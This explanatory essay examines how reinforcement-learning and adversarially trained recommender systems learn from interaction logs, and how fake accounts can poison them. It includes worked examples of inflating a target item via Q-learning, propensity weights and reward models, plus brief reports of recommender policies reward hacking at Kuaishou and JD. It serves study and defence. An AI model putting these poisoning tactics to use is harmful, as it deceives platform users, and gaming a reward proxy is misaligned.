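# Deep reinforcement learning and adversarial networks in recommender systems, and their exposure to injected data

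## Recommenders, interaction logs and injected data

A recommender system chooses which items from a large catalogue, such as films, songs, products or news stories, to show each user. Online shops and social media depend on these systems, and Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, also note their use in healthcare and education. In the simplest design, a model gives every item a score for a given user, such as the probability of a purchase, and the service displays the items with the highest scores. Newer generative recommenders produce the identifier of the next item token by token, much as a language model produces text.

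Recommenders that use deep reinforcement learning and those that train two neural networks against each other both learn from records of what people clicked, watched or bought. Anyone who can open an account can add to those records, and so can influence, at least a little, what the model learns. The question here is how much influence they can have.

### What one line of a log contains

An interaction log is a service's stored record of the items it showed its users and how they responded. Companies rarely publish these logs. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually large public one, with 4.79 billion events from one million users of Yandex's music streaming service over about eleven months. Each listening event has a user number, a track number, a time, the track's length, the percentage the user played, and a flag showing whether the user found the track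 alone or the service recommended it.

Likes and dislikes are explicit feedback, since the user states an opinion. Plays, purchases and skips are implicit feedback, which is far more common. The Yandex data contain about fifty listens for every like. Implicit feedback is also harder to interpret, because a skipped song may mean dislike or only that the song did not suit the moment, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Many recommenders therefore use a table in which one marks a positive response and zero means "unknown", as in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026).

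An invented film service with three users might have this log:

| User | Time | Film | How the user came to it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monday 19:02 | A | recommended | watched 94% |
| Ana | Monday 21:10 | B | recommended | did not open |
| Ben | Monday 20:15 | A | recommended | watched 88% |
| Ben | Tuesday 18:40 | C | searched | watched 100% |
| Chloe | Tuesday 20:05 | A | recommended | watched 12% |
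| Chloe | Tuesday 21:30 | C | searched | watched 97% |

Suppose the service uses a crude rule that finds the other people who finished the same films as a user and recommends whatever else those people finished most often. Ana finished film A. Ben finished it too, and he also finished film C, so the rule recommends C to Ana. Chloe gave up on A, so her viewing does not affect Ana's recommendations. Film D is in the catalogue, but nobody has watched it, so the rule won't recommend it to anyone.

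Now somebody opens two new accounts, searches for films A and D, and plays both to the end on each account. Two people now appear to have finished both A and D, while only one has finished both A and C, so the next time the service runs its rule, it recommends D to Ana. The four added rows are injected data, the two rows under each new account make up a fake profile, and D is the target item. The attacker did not change the records of Ana, Ben or Chloe. A real service uses a neural network instead of the counting rule and has far more rows, but much of the information still comes from which items occur together, and attackers can still fake those patterns.

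### Feedback that the system partly causes

Four of the six genuine rows above exist because the service recommended something. In the Yandex data, 48.74% of listens and 42.30% of likes came through recommendations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, call this a feedback loop, in which people's choices train the system, which then influences their later choices. If the system happens to promote an item, the item sells more, and the system treats the extra sales as a sign of quality and promotes it further.

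Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the feedback loop using purchase records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm. Each simulated user chose an item from the recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently, and they retrained the recommender at regular intervals. The variety of items each user consumed fell over time with every recommender they tried. Because the users were simulated, the result shows what the loop can do under plausible rules of choice, but not how strongly it affects real people.

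The loop can strengthen or weaken the effect of injected data. If Ana watches film D, the false rows have led to a genuine one that also supports it. If she ignores it, the log gains evidence against D. An experiment that trains a recommender once on the poisoned data and then stops captures neither effect.

The loop also leaves gaps in the log. The log contains no response from Ana to film C because the service never showed it to her, and more rows about films A and B will not supply that response.

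### Reinforcement learning and adversarial training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving a score. The state is the situation in which it acts, which for a recommender is the user's history so far. The action is the item or list it shows, and the reward is a number that scores the user's response. The policy is the rule that gives each possible recommendation a probability in a given state, and in "deep" reinforcement learning it is usually a neural network. When the service showed film B to Ana, the state was "has finished A", the action was B, and the reward was presumably zero. Reinforcement learning can also credit a recommendation with what follows later, such as the user coming back the next day. Practising on paying customers is costly, so a new policy often learns from the log of an older one, called the behaviour policy. A bandit is the simplest related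 system. It has a fixed set of options, called arms, and in its basic form no state, and it must divide its tries between the arm that has given the best rewards so far and arms it knows little about.

Adversarial training uses a pair of networks. The generator produces samples, such as items that a given user might choose or invented sequences of clicks. The discriminator receives a mixture of these samples and records from the log, and tries to tell them apart. The two networks train against each other, and the generator's output gradually comes to resemble the log. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to an attack on the system, and the training gives no assurance that the system would withstand one. The discriminator learns what is genuine only from the log, so it treats any fake profile in the log as real behaviour.

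### Poisoning and test-time perturbation

Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by injecting or altering training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes it from evasion, here called test-time perturbation, in which the attacker alters the input to an already trained model to change its output. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) studies test-time perturbations against recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. A perturbation affects only the recommendations made from the altered input, whereas a poisoned model can give bad recommendations to people whose own records are genuine, as happened to Ana.

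In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. NIST describes these attacks as requiring control of both training and test data. Recommenders weaken that requirement, because real users can supply the trigger. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a popular item as the trigger and injects histories in which the target item follows it, so the trigger is present whenever a user buys or watches the popular item.

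### Describing an attacker

A seller may want to promote an item or demote a rival's, while a competing platform may want to degrade the recommendations as a whole. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) formulates all of these goals as two nested problems. The inner problem is the victim model's ordinary training on the real and false data together. The outer problem is to choose the false data so that the trained model does what the attacker wants. Solving this exactly would require access to the victim model, so attackers often train a substitute and hope that false data that works on it will also work on the victim.

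Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model and its training data. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, apart perhaps from seeing the system's outputs. NIST puts a range of gray-box cases in between, including attackers who hold data distributed like the training data. Several recommender attacks called "black-box" are gray-box under this scheme. In *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker holds part of the platform's data or data from a closely related source. The attacker in *AlignPoison* has no user data but can submit any history to the recommender and read the resulting list. The attacker in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) sees only the lists that its own fake accounts receive, which is about what an ordinary outsider could see. "Shilling" is an older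 word for poisoning with fake profiles.

The budget has two parts, the number of accounts and the number of actions each account performs. Studies usually state the number of accounts as a share of all users. For a platform with a million users, Mao and colleagues calculate that a 1% share means 10,000 accounts and a 0.05% share means 500. The shares vary widely. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) adds fake users equal to 10% of the group it targets, two hundred times the smallest share in *IndirectAD*. Success at 10% is weak evidence of what a seller with a few hundred accounts could do. Small shares can mislead in the other direction when the dataset is small. MovieLens 1M, one of the datasets in *IndirectAD*, has about 6,000 users, so 0.05% of it is three accounts.

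### Hit ratio

Poisoning studies usually report success as a hit ratio, the share of real users whose recommendation list contains the target item. The number after the "@" is the length of the list, so HR@20 covers the top 20 places. If 1,000 real users each get a list of 20 and the target appears in 30 of those lists, HR@20 is 3%.

With 0.1% fake accounts on a dataset of Amazon book purchases, Mao and colleagues raised the target item's HR@20 to 1.14% against one common type of recommender, where the closest comparable attack achieved zero. With 0.05% fake accounts, they reached 0.38%. If that second result held on a platform with a million users, 500 fake accounts would get the item seen by about 3,800 people, but a test on a public dataset cannot establish that it would hold at that scale.

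Papers use the same label for different calculations. If the target was already in 12 of the 1,000 users' lists before the attack, the attack added 1.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report this kind of before-and-after difference in *AlignPoison*. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) counts only users who have not yet interacted with the target. If 200 of the users had already bought the item and the service does not offer it to them again, this gives 30 out of 800, or 3.75%.

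The choice of test users can affect the results more than any of this. In one *AlignPoison* test, the injected histories lifted the target into the top ten for an additional 43.3% of the test histories, but all the test histories ended with the trigger item. That figure is therefore not comparable with the 1.14% in *IndirectAD*, which covers real users in general.

Some definitions of hit ratio measure something else. The abstract of *PARL* (2024), a study of poisoning against reinforcement learning recommenders, defines it as the proportion of recommendations that result in an interaction, such as a click. If the 1,000 users clicked 500 of the 20,000 items on their lists, the ratio would be 2.5%, and it could change even if the target item's position did not. This definition seems odd because the method described in the same abstract works by improving the target's rank. *Single-Node Trigger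 Backdoor Attacks* uses HR@N to mean the number of listed items that the user actually interacted with, which is a measure of accuracy.

### What a fake account controls

An attacker who runs a fake account decides what it searches for, what it opens, in what order, and how it responds, and so controls the account's history. The attacker does not control other people's records or what the system shows the account.

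Some theoretical work gives the attacker far more access. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), the attacker can alter the reward in any round before the learner receives it. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), Zeng, He and colleagues object that nobody can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real restaurant customers. Their attacker can only add records, and each record must carry a permissible value, such as a click or one to five stars. However, a fake user can review any restaurant without waiting for the system to recommend it, which an attacker who only alters rewards cannot do.

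That freedom depends on the recommender under attack learning from feedback on items it did not recommend. Many recommenders do, including the counting rule in the film example, where the two fake accounts reached film D by searching for it. A reinforcement learning recommender may not. Its training record consists of a state, an action and a reward, and the action is the system's own choice. The fake account supplies the history that makes up the state and the response that becomes the reward, but it cannot choose the action. If the service trains its policy only on rows marked "recommended", an account that finds film D by searching teaches the policy nothing directly about showing D. The attacker would have to build a history that leads the system to offer D, wait for the offer, and then respond to it. If the system almost never shows an item, the attacker has very few chances to do this.

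An experiment that lets the attacker write complete records, including the action, gives the attacker more control than an account alone would. How much this matters depends on whether the service trains on searches as well as recommendations, how often it tries out unfamiliar items, and which accounts it discards before training.

### Proofs, experiments and live platforms

Proofs give the firmest conclusions about the simplest learners. Zeng and colleagues prove that bounded false records can make certain bandit algorithms choose the attacker's arm in nearly every round, even as the ratio of false records to rounds approaches zero. The result holds for any learner that meets its conditions, but a neural recommender trained in batches on a filtered log generally does not.

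Researchers can run controlled experiments on the neural networks themselves. They take a public dataset, add fake profiles, train the victim model, and compare it with a copy trained on clean data. Since only the injected rows differ, they must have caused any gap beyond the ordinary variation between training runs. The weakness of these experiments is that they may not resemble a working service. Most public datasets are much smaller than industrial logs, and Ploshkin and colleagues warn that models trained on small data often do worse when scaled up. Mao and colleagues state that they measured the effect of poisoning under a small budget and did not test it against registration costs, bot detection or other anti-abuse measures. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a new policy will recommend things that the log contains no responses to. Researchers often fill this gap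 with a user simulator, a model of user behaviour learned from logs, and the result can be no better than the simulator.

Experiments on live platforms avoid these doubts but have other limits. Barlacchi and colleagues note that online experiments are realistic but constrained by platform policies, short observation periods and limited scale. An outsider who pays for fake engagement can see an item rise in the rankings, but usually can't tell which records the platform kept, when it retrained its recommender, or whether the item would have risen anyway.

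## How reinforcement learning recommenders learn from logged feedback

A false click can strongly affect training under one method and barely affect it under another, because each method uses the log differently. Q-learning estimates the immediate and future reward from recommending an item. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly, without that estimate. Since 2025, some large platforms have trained generative recommenders on scores from a reward model that was itself trained on the log.

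All of these methods treat a user's session as a chain: a state $s_0$, an item $a_0$, a reward $r_0$, the next state $s_1$, and so on. The return from step $t$ adds up the rewards from that step onwards and counts later ones for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a click two recommendations from now counts for 0.81 of an immediate click.

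### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates, for a state $s$ and an item $a$, the return $Q(s,a)$ that the service can expect if it shows $a$ now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Each logged step supplies the state, the item, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. From these the learner computes a target and moves its old estimate part of the way towards it:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

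$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\text{target} - Q(s,a)]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update. In deep Q-learning, a neural network computes $Q$, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the target. After training, the policy recommends the item with the highest $Q$.

Only $r$ in the target comes from the log. The rest is the learner's own current estimate for the next state, which is how value, including false value, passes back from later steps to earlier ones. In an invented example, a film service uses a discount factor of 0.9, and a user has just finished film A. If the service shows film B next, viewers give an average reward of 0.5 and then leave. If it shows film C, they give only 0.2 and arrive in the state "finished A and C". In that state, the service sometimes shows film D, which nobody watches, and no other film earns any reward.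 So $Q$ is 0.5 for B and 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2 for C, and the policy shows B.

An attacker's accounts now search for A and C, play both, wait until the service offers D, and play it to the end for a reward of 1. If six of the ten records of D in that state are now false, the estimate for D settles near 0.6. The next time the learner processes a genuine step from A to C, the target is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.74. C now ranks above B, so the service starts recommending C and then D to everyone who finished A. The false reward reached C's estimate through genuine viewers' records, without the attacker faking any response to a recommendation of C.

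Each further step back multiplies the effect by 0.9. The target uses only the highest estimate in that state, so low estimates for the other films do not dilute the false one. But if one of those films had a genuine estimate of 0.7, the target would use that instead, and the false 0.6 would not affect the estimates for earlier states.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts reinforcement learning with dynamic programming, an older family of methods that needs the true probabilities of every reward and every next state. Q-learning uses only sampled steps, so it has no independent description of how users behave that could reveal a false step.

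Q-learning can train a recommender directly on another system's log because its training target doesn't use the old policy's probabilities. However, it can be unstable when a neural network computes the estimates, and Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, chose a policy-gradient method for YouTube for that reason. Some designs combine the two approaches. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) starts from ordinary next-item prediction and multiplies the training loss for each logged item by its advantage, the amount by which its estimated return exceeds the average for that state. If the item's return is overestimated, the network learns to copy the logged choice more strongly.

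### Policy gradients and the propensity weight

A policy-gradient method works on the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ itself, the probability of showing item $a$ in state $s$. The method that Chen and colleagues adapted, REINFORCE, changes the network's parameters in this direction:

$$\sum_t R_t \,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For each logged recommendation, the update makes that item more probable in that state, in proportion to the return that followed. The probabilities add up to one, so the other items become slightly less probable.

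In the YouTube system, a recurrent network condensed the user's history into a vector, and a softmax function turned scores into probabilities across millions of videos. The team summed rewards over four to ten hours and gave a reward of zero to any video the user did not click. A return of zero makes the corresponding term in the training update zero, so genuine users who ignored a promoted video did not directly lower its probability. That probability fell only as other videos earned clicks.

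A false reward also affects training differently here than in Q-learning. The return comes from the rewards that one account actually gave, so a fake account's click adds credit only to earlier recommendations in its own session. The network still generalises from that session to similar users.

The trouble with applying this formula to a log is that the old policy chose the items. Chen and colleagues write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the behaviour policy's probability of showing the item, which is its propensity, and multiply each term by a weight:

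$$w(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

An item appears in the log with frequency $\beta$ and would appear with frequency $\pi$ under the new policy, so weighting it by $\pi/\beta$ makes it count as often as it would have appeared under the new policy. An exact correction would also multiply by the corresponding ratio for every later step and by a term for how often each policy reaches the state. A product of many ratios has high variance, so the YouTube team kept only the current step's ratio and accepted a small bias.

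Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with ten items and no states. Item $i$ always gives reward $i$, so the best policy always shows item 10. The old policy favors low-reward items, showing item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$. Without correction, learning converges to a policy that shows item $i$ with probability $i(11-i)/220$, which is proportional to the item's reward times its probability under the old policy.

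| Item | Reward | Propensity | Final probability without correction | Weight if the new policy starts out uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10/55 | 10/220 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 5 | 6/55 | 30/220 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 6 | 5/55 | 30/220 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/55 | 10/220 | 5.5 |

Item 10 ends up with a probability of 10/220, under 5%, the same as the worst item. The average reward rises from 4 under the old policy to 5.5, which is no better than choosing at random. With the correction, each record of item 10 has ten times the weight of a record of item 1, to make up for being a tenth as common. Learning then moves all the probability to item 10.

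#### Estimating the propensity

YouTube had no stored propensities to divide by. Several recommenders contributed to the log, the team did not control all of them, and some always showed their top choice. So the team trained a second softmax on the same user vector to predict which video the mixture of old recommenders would show, using every recommendation, clicked or not. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic* uses a cruder estimate, taking an item's overall frequency in the data as its propensity in every state. With it, the correction improved a propensity-weighted accuracy score for clicks but not for purchases, which were too rare for stable weights.

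#### Capping

A very small propensity produces a very large weight, and a few lucky clicks can then dominate training. The usual answer is to cap the weight at a constant $c$:

$$\bar w(s,a) = \min\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},\ c\right)$$

A lower cap makes training steadier but the correction less complete. YouTube's cap was $e^3$, about 20. When the team raised it to $e^5$, about 148, in a live test that involved no attack, the time users spent watching fell by 0.52%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have overfitted to a few logged videos that happened to get high rewards.

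#### The top-K variant

The simple correction aims at the single best item, but YouTube shows a page. If the system draws $K$ videos from the policy, a given video appears at least once with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Training on that probability instead of $\pi$ adds a multiplier to the weight:

$$\lambda_K = K\,(1-\pi(a \mid s))^{K-1}$$

With YouTube's $K$ of 16, the multiplier is 15.5 for a video at probability 0.002, 3.3 at 0.1 and about 0.0005 at 0.5. The update strongly raises a rewarded video's probability until the video is likely to appear on the page, then almost stops, which leaves room for other videos. In a second ten-item simulation, with rewards of 10 and 9 for the first two items and 1 for the rest, the simple correction gave nearly all the probability to the first item, while the top-K version kept a substantial share for the second. In live use, the top-K version increased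 watch time by 0.85% over the simple correction. A promoted video starts with a low probability, so the multiplier also helps it at first.

#### A 2026 version

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the Yandex music log. It multiplies up to ten successive ratios in each weight instead of using one, and caps the product at 0.5, compared with YouTube's cap of 20. The reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track played. A fake account that likes a track and plays it through therefore produces a reward of 1.1, and one that only plays it through produces 0.1.

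The policy could not be tested on listeners, so its session reward was estimated from the log. The estimate that best matched the observed scale gave 0.631 for the corrected policy, 0.613 for the same policy without correction, and 0.605 for plain next-track prediction. An estimate based only on weighted records gave 1.47, while the real sessions averaged 0.59. Propensity weights can therefore produce large errors even when nobody has tampered with the log.

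### Twenty false clicks on a rare item

In this invented example, a service has logged 1,000 recommendations, and each click counts as a reward of 1. The service showed item A 500 times and users clicked it 50 times, so A's propensity is 0.5 and its click rate is 10%. It showed item B, which had a propensity of 0.002, twice, and nobody clicked.

To estimate what a policy that always shows one item would earn per recommendation, add up the weighted clicks on that item and divide by the number of records $N$. Such a policy has $\pi = 1$ for its item, so the weight is $1/\beta$:

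$$\hat V(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{clicks on } a} \frac{1}{\beta(a)}$$

This gives 50 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.10 for A, which is its true click rate, and zero for B. An attacker now adds 20 false records to the log of the service showing B and the user clicking, so $N$ becomes 1,020.

| How the service weights the records | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, each click counts once | 0.05 | 0.02 |
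| Original propensities, no cap | 0.10 | 9.8 |
| Original propensities, weights capped at 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Propensities re-estimated from the poisoned log | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The figure of 9.8 is impossible, since no item can earn more than one click per showing. A weight of 500 makes each record of B count as 500 occasions when the policy could have shown it. That would be correct if the policy had produced these records, but it did not.

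Capping at 10 removes most of the damage, but B still looks twice as good as A. At YouTube's cap of 20, it would look four times as good. Any cap below 5 keeps A ahead in this example, but a cap as low as 0.5 applies to both items, so every click counts equally again and the correction is lost. Capping also underrates new items with genuine clicks. If both of B's original viewers had clicked it, the uncapped estimate would have been 2 × 500 / 1,000 = 1.0, but the estimate capped at 10 would have been only 0.02, well behind A.

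If the service re-estimates propensities from the log, B now accounts for 22 of 1,020 records, so its propensity rises to about 0.022 and its weight falls to about 46. The result is B's click rate in the log, 20 out of 22. This avoids multiplying by 500, but the service still estimates that nine in ten people like B. A system like YouTube's, which trains its propensity network on the same stream of events, would give a result between those with and without re-estimation, depending on how quickly that network adjusts to the new records.

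In training, the weight is $\pi/\beta$ rather than $1/\beta$. If the new policy starts as a copy of the old one, every weight starts at 1, so a false click on B counts the same as a real click on A. As the false clicks make B more probable, their weight grows, which makes the next update on B larger. With the original propensity, a cap of 10 stops this growth once the new policy's probability of B exceeds 0.02.

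All of this assumes that the attacker can write records in which the service showed B. An account that can only respond to what the policy shows it would see B once in 500 requests, so it would need about 10,000 requests to click B 20 times, ten times the genuine traffic in the example. Those requests would also add thousands of ignored recommendations to the log, so B's estimated value, with the original propensity and no cap, would be 10,000 / 11,000 = 0.91 instead of 9.8. When the propensity is correct, $M$ requests produce about $M\beta$ showings with a weight of $1/\beta$ each, a total weight of about $M$ however rare the item is. The 20 forged records had the same total weight as 10,000 requests. In a catalogue of millions, an item's propensity may be one in a million, and 20 showings would then take about 20 million requests.

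An attacker can shorten the wait by giving the account a history that suits B. If B's propensity is 0.1 for people with that history, 200 requests yield about 20 showings. Each click then has a weight of only 10 if the service estimates propensities state by state, as YouTube did. If the service instead uses one overall frequency per item, it keeps dividing by about 0.002 until the estimate catches up, so the attacker gets both frequent showings and large weights. Exploration also helps the attacker. YouTube served a small share of users from a policy that sampled its recommendations, to collect responses to videos it would otherwise rarely show, and a fake account in that group would also see rare videos more often.

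Searching for B would avoid the wait only if the service counted searches and direct visits as training actions. Matveev and colleagues exclude them and train their policy and propensity model only on recommended tracks. This removes slightly over half of the Yandex listens from the actions that the policy learns from. A track that the user searched for still enters the history that makes up the state, so an account can use searches to choose which state its later responses will affect. The YouTube system likewise recorded videos that a recommender had shown.

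### Generative recommenders and reward models

Matveev and colleagues built a user simulator with ordinary supervised training to fill the gaps in the log, and other researchers build theirs with adversarial networks. The largest platforms now usually fill the gaps with a reward model, which predicts the reward of any possible recommendation, and use a generative recommender as the policy.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a recommender that represents each video as a semantic identifier, a sequence of three codes that runs from coarse to fine, so that similar videos share codes. The recommender trains on about 18 billion samples a day to predict the identifiers of videos that users saw. This stage can only teach it to imitate the older system that chose those videos, so the team added reinforcement learning.

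The reward model takes a user and a video and produces a single number $p$, the P-Score. It learns from the labels $y_x$ that users leave behind, where $x$ stands for a click, a long view, a like and so on, each with a weight $w_x$:

$$L = -\sum_x w_x\,[\,y_x \log p + (1-y_x)\log(1-p)\,]$$

Kuaishou samples 1% of users from the stream. For each of them the recommender generates 512 videos, and the reward model scores every one. Training then uses a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method first developed for language models, which compares each candidate with the rest of its group of $G$:

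$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes candidates with a positive advantage $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. It multiplies $A_i$ by the ratio of the policy's current probability for the item to its probability when it generated the item, and limits how far that ratio can go. The ratio resembles the off-policy weight above, but its denominator comes from a recent copy of the same policy instead of an old recommender, so a click on a rare video is not multiplied by 500.

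The scaling can give a small lead in reward the same advantage as a large one, because the formula measures the gap in units of the group's own spread. Suppose a group has four candidates with rewards of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31. The last one's advantage is 1.73, and it would still be 1.73 if its reward were 0.90. When the candidates are this close, false feedback only has to raise the reward model's score for the target by 0.01 to make it the winner of its group.

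The reward model scores a video only if the recommender generates its identifier, so inflating the target video's reward has no effect on its own. An attacker therefore also has to influence the recommender through the imitation stage. Kuaishou discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time at that stage, but a fake account can pass this filter by letting videos run. Five hundred accounts that each watch 100 videos a day would supply only about three in every million of OneRec's daily samples, though those samples could still outnumber the genuine ones for an obscure video. In principle, an attacker could also influence the identifiers, since Kuaishou trains its item representations partly on pairs of videos that the same people clicked.

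*GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online retailer JD that ties the reward more closely to the log. Its reward model scores each generated product between 0 and 1, and a gate sets the score to zero if the product is irrelevant to the user. If the recommender generates a product that the user clicked or ordered on the logged page, that product gets the highest reward in the group, whatever its score. The training loss also includes a term that directly raises the probability of those products. The aim was to keep the reward model's errors from penalising products people liked. But if a fake account clicks the target product when the page offers it, the same rule guarantees that product the top reward whenever the recommender generates it, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the reward model.

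A policy that trains against a model can also exploit that model's mistakes without an attacker's help, which researchers call reward hacking. At JD, the gate dealt with generated identifiers that scored well but had nothing to do with the user. Without the gate, the share of test cases in which the user's real next product was among the 50 generated fell from 74.4% to 70.2%. At Kuaishou, one change to the training raised the predicted viewing rate by 5.6% but the actual time spent in the app by only 0.04%, and the team attributed the difference to slight reward hacking. Without later filtering, OneRec also showed noticeably more of the repurposed clips that content farms produce, so Kuaishou scaled down their rewards and cut their exposure by 9.59%. As far as the report shows, these farms made videos that the system already rated highly and did not inject any data.

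Reward models also err on honest data, and *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) addresses that noise. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show that GRPO can itself be unstable. Its update for a below-average candidate can grow without limit as the probability ratio rises, so that a few low-scoring items dominate training. OneRec limits the ratio for those items in advance. In Zheng and colleagues' setting, the reward comes from a frozen teacher model, so new false feedback cannot affect the reward until someone retrains the teacher.

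Matveev and colleagues object that systems like OneRec bring the recommender into line with the reward model and do not really optimise long-term reward. If they are right, the quality of the reward model's training data largely determines what the policy learns. Some designs make that link more direct still. In Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, the reward model steers the recommender while it is writing the identifier. The probability $P$ of each candidate code changes according to its predicted reward $R$:

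$$Q(j) \propto P(j)\,e^{R(j)/\tau}$$

A smaller $\tau$ gives the reward more influence. At $\tau = 0.5$, raising a code's reward by 1 multiplies its odds relative to the others by about 7.4. The recommender itself needs no retraining, so false feedback that has reached the reward model affects recommendations as soon as the service loads the new version of that model.

### What platforms have deployed

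YouTube's system dates from the late 2010s, when few live tests of reinforcement learning in recommenders had been published. Such tests are now common, but nearly all come from the companies that built the systems and compare them with those companies' own earlier versions.

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic in its two main video feeds, which have 400 million daily users. After reinforcement learning, the recommender alone roughly matched the existing system. When the reward model used in that training also picked the final videos from those OneRec generated, time in the app rose by 0.54% in one feed and 1.24% in the other. Kuaishou then moved about a quarter of requests to OneRec, and all requests in its local-services business, where sales had risen by 21%.

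In a month-long test on JD's home page, GenRec got 9.5% more clicks and 8.7% more transactions than the existing pipeline, and JD has deployed it fully. Without its reinforcement learning stage, the same model got 8.5% more clicks and 7.3% more transactions, so that stage improved each by only roughly 1%.

Other platforms use reinforcement learning to look beyond the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) estimates an item's value over the rest of the session. In a test with 40 million users of a video service, it increased watches of at least ten seconds by 15.81% over a policy that considered only one step. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reported far smaller gains on Kuaishou's short videos, with 0.131% more watch time and 0.021% better weekly retention, although on a platform that size the retention gain still represents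 many people. Different baselines account for part of the gap, so the percentages do not rank the methods.

Matveev and colleagues (2026) report only offline results and name the lack of a live test as their main limitation. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test on the home page of 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site. Sales value rose by 3.4% over fifteen days against the existing generative recommender, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 6.1%. In their method, HERO, the recommender generates identifiers and then learns from the probabilities that two teacher models assign to each code, one teacher for popular products and one for the rest. The training uses no reward. Reinforcement learning is widely used, but when they tried one such method, GRPO, offline on the same site's data, it found slightly fewer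 of the products people clicked than plain supervised training did, 56.9% against 57.4%.

How soon a false click could affect recommendations depends on how often the model is retrained. YouTube's model trained continuously on events less than a day old. *AIGQ* (2026), which suggests search queries on the home page of the shopping site Taobao, updates its policy daily by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on click-through rates. In a ten-day live test, daily updates increased click-through compared with a fixed policy. They also allow a fake account's clicks to affect the next day's reward, unless Taobao filters them out.

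## How adversarially trained recommenders learn from logged feedback

Adversarial training serves two purposes in recommendation. In IRGAN and CFGAN, the generator is itself the recommender, and a discriminator trained on the log guides its training. Other researchers use adversarial training to build a user simulator, then train a reinforcement learning policy on the simulator instead of on customers.

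### IRGAN

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *IRGAN*, adapted adversarial training to web search, question answering and recommendation. In the recommendation version, the generator $p_\theta(i \mid u)$ gives each item $i$ a probability for user $u$. The discriminator computes a raw score $f_\phi(u,i)$ and converts it into a probability that the item came from the user's real preferences, $D(i \mid u) = 1/(1+e^{-f_\phi(u,i)})$. The two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

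$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_u \Big( \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p_{\text{true}}(i \mid u)}[\log D(i \mid u)] + \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p_\theta(i \mid u)}[\log(1-D(i \mid u))] \Big)$$

Nobody can observe $p_{\text{true}}$, the user's actual preferences, so the user's logged positives stand in for it. The discriminator raises the two models' shared objective by giving high probabilities to logged items and low probabilities to the generator's picks. The generator lowers the objective by picking items that the discriminator scores highly.

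An image generator can adjust a pixel slightly and see whether the discriminator's output improves. An item in a catalogue has no such slight adjustment. IRGAN therefore trains its generator by policy gradient, like YouTube's recommender, but the reward comes from the discriminator instead of a user:

$$\nabla_\theta J(u) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(i_k \mid u)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{f_\phi(u,i_k)}\big)$$

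Training goes as follows:

1. Train both networks on the log in the ordinary way.
2. Draw $K$ items per user from the generator, and raise or lower each item's probability according to how its reward compares with the average.
3. Draw fresh items from the generator as negative examples, add the user's logged items as positive examples, and train the discriminator on both.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

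False records enter at steps 1 and 3 as positive examples, regardless of how the user found the item. Wang and colleagues counted every five-star rating in their data as a positive, so a fake account that searched for the target item and gave it five stars would supply one without waiting for a recommendation.

### A false positive in IRGAN's reward

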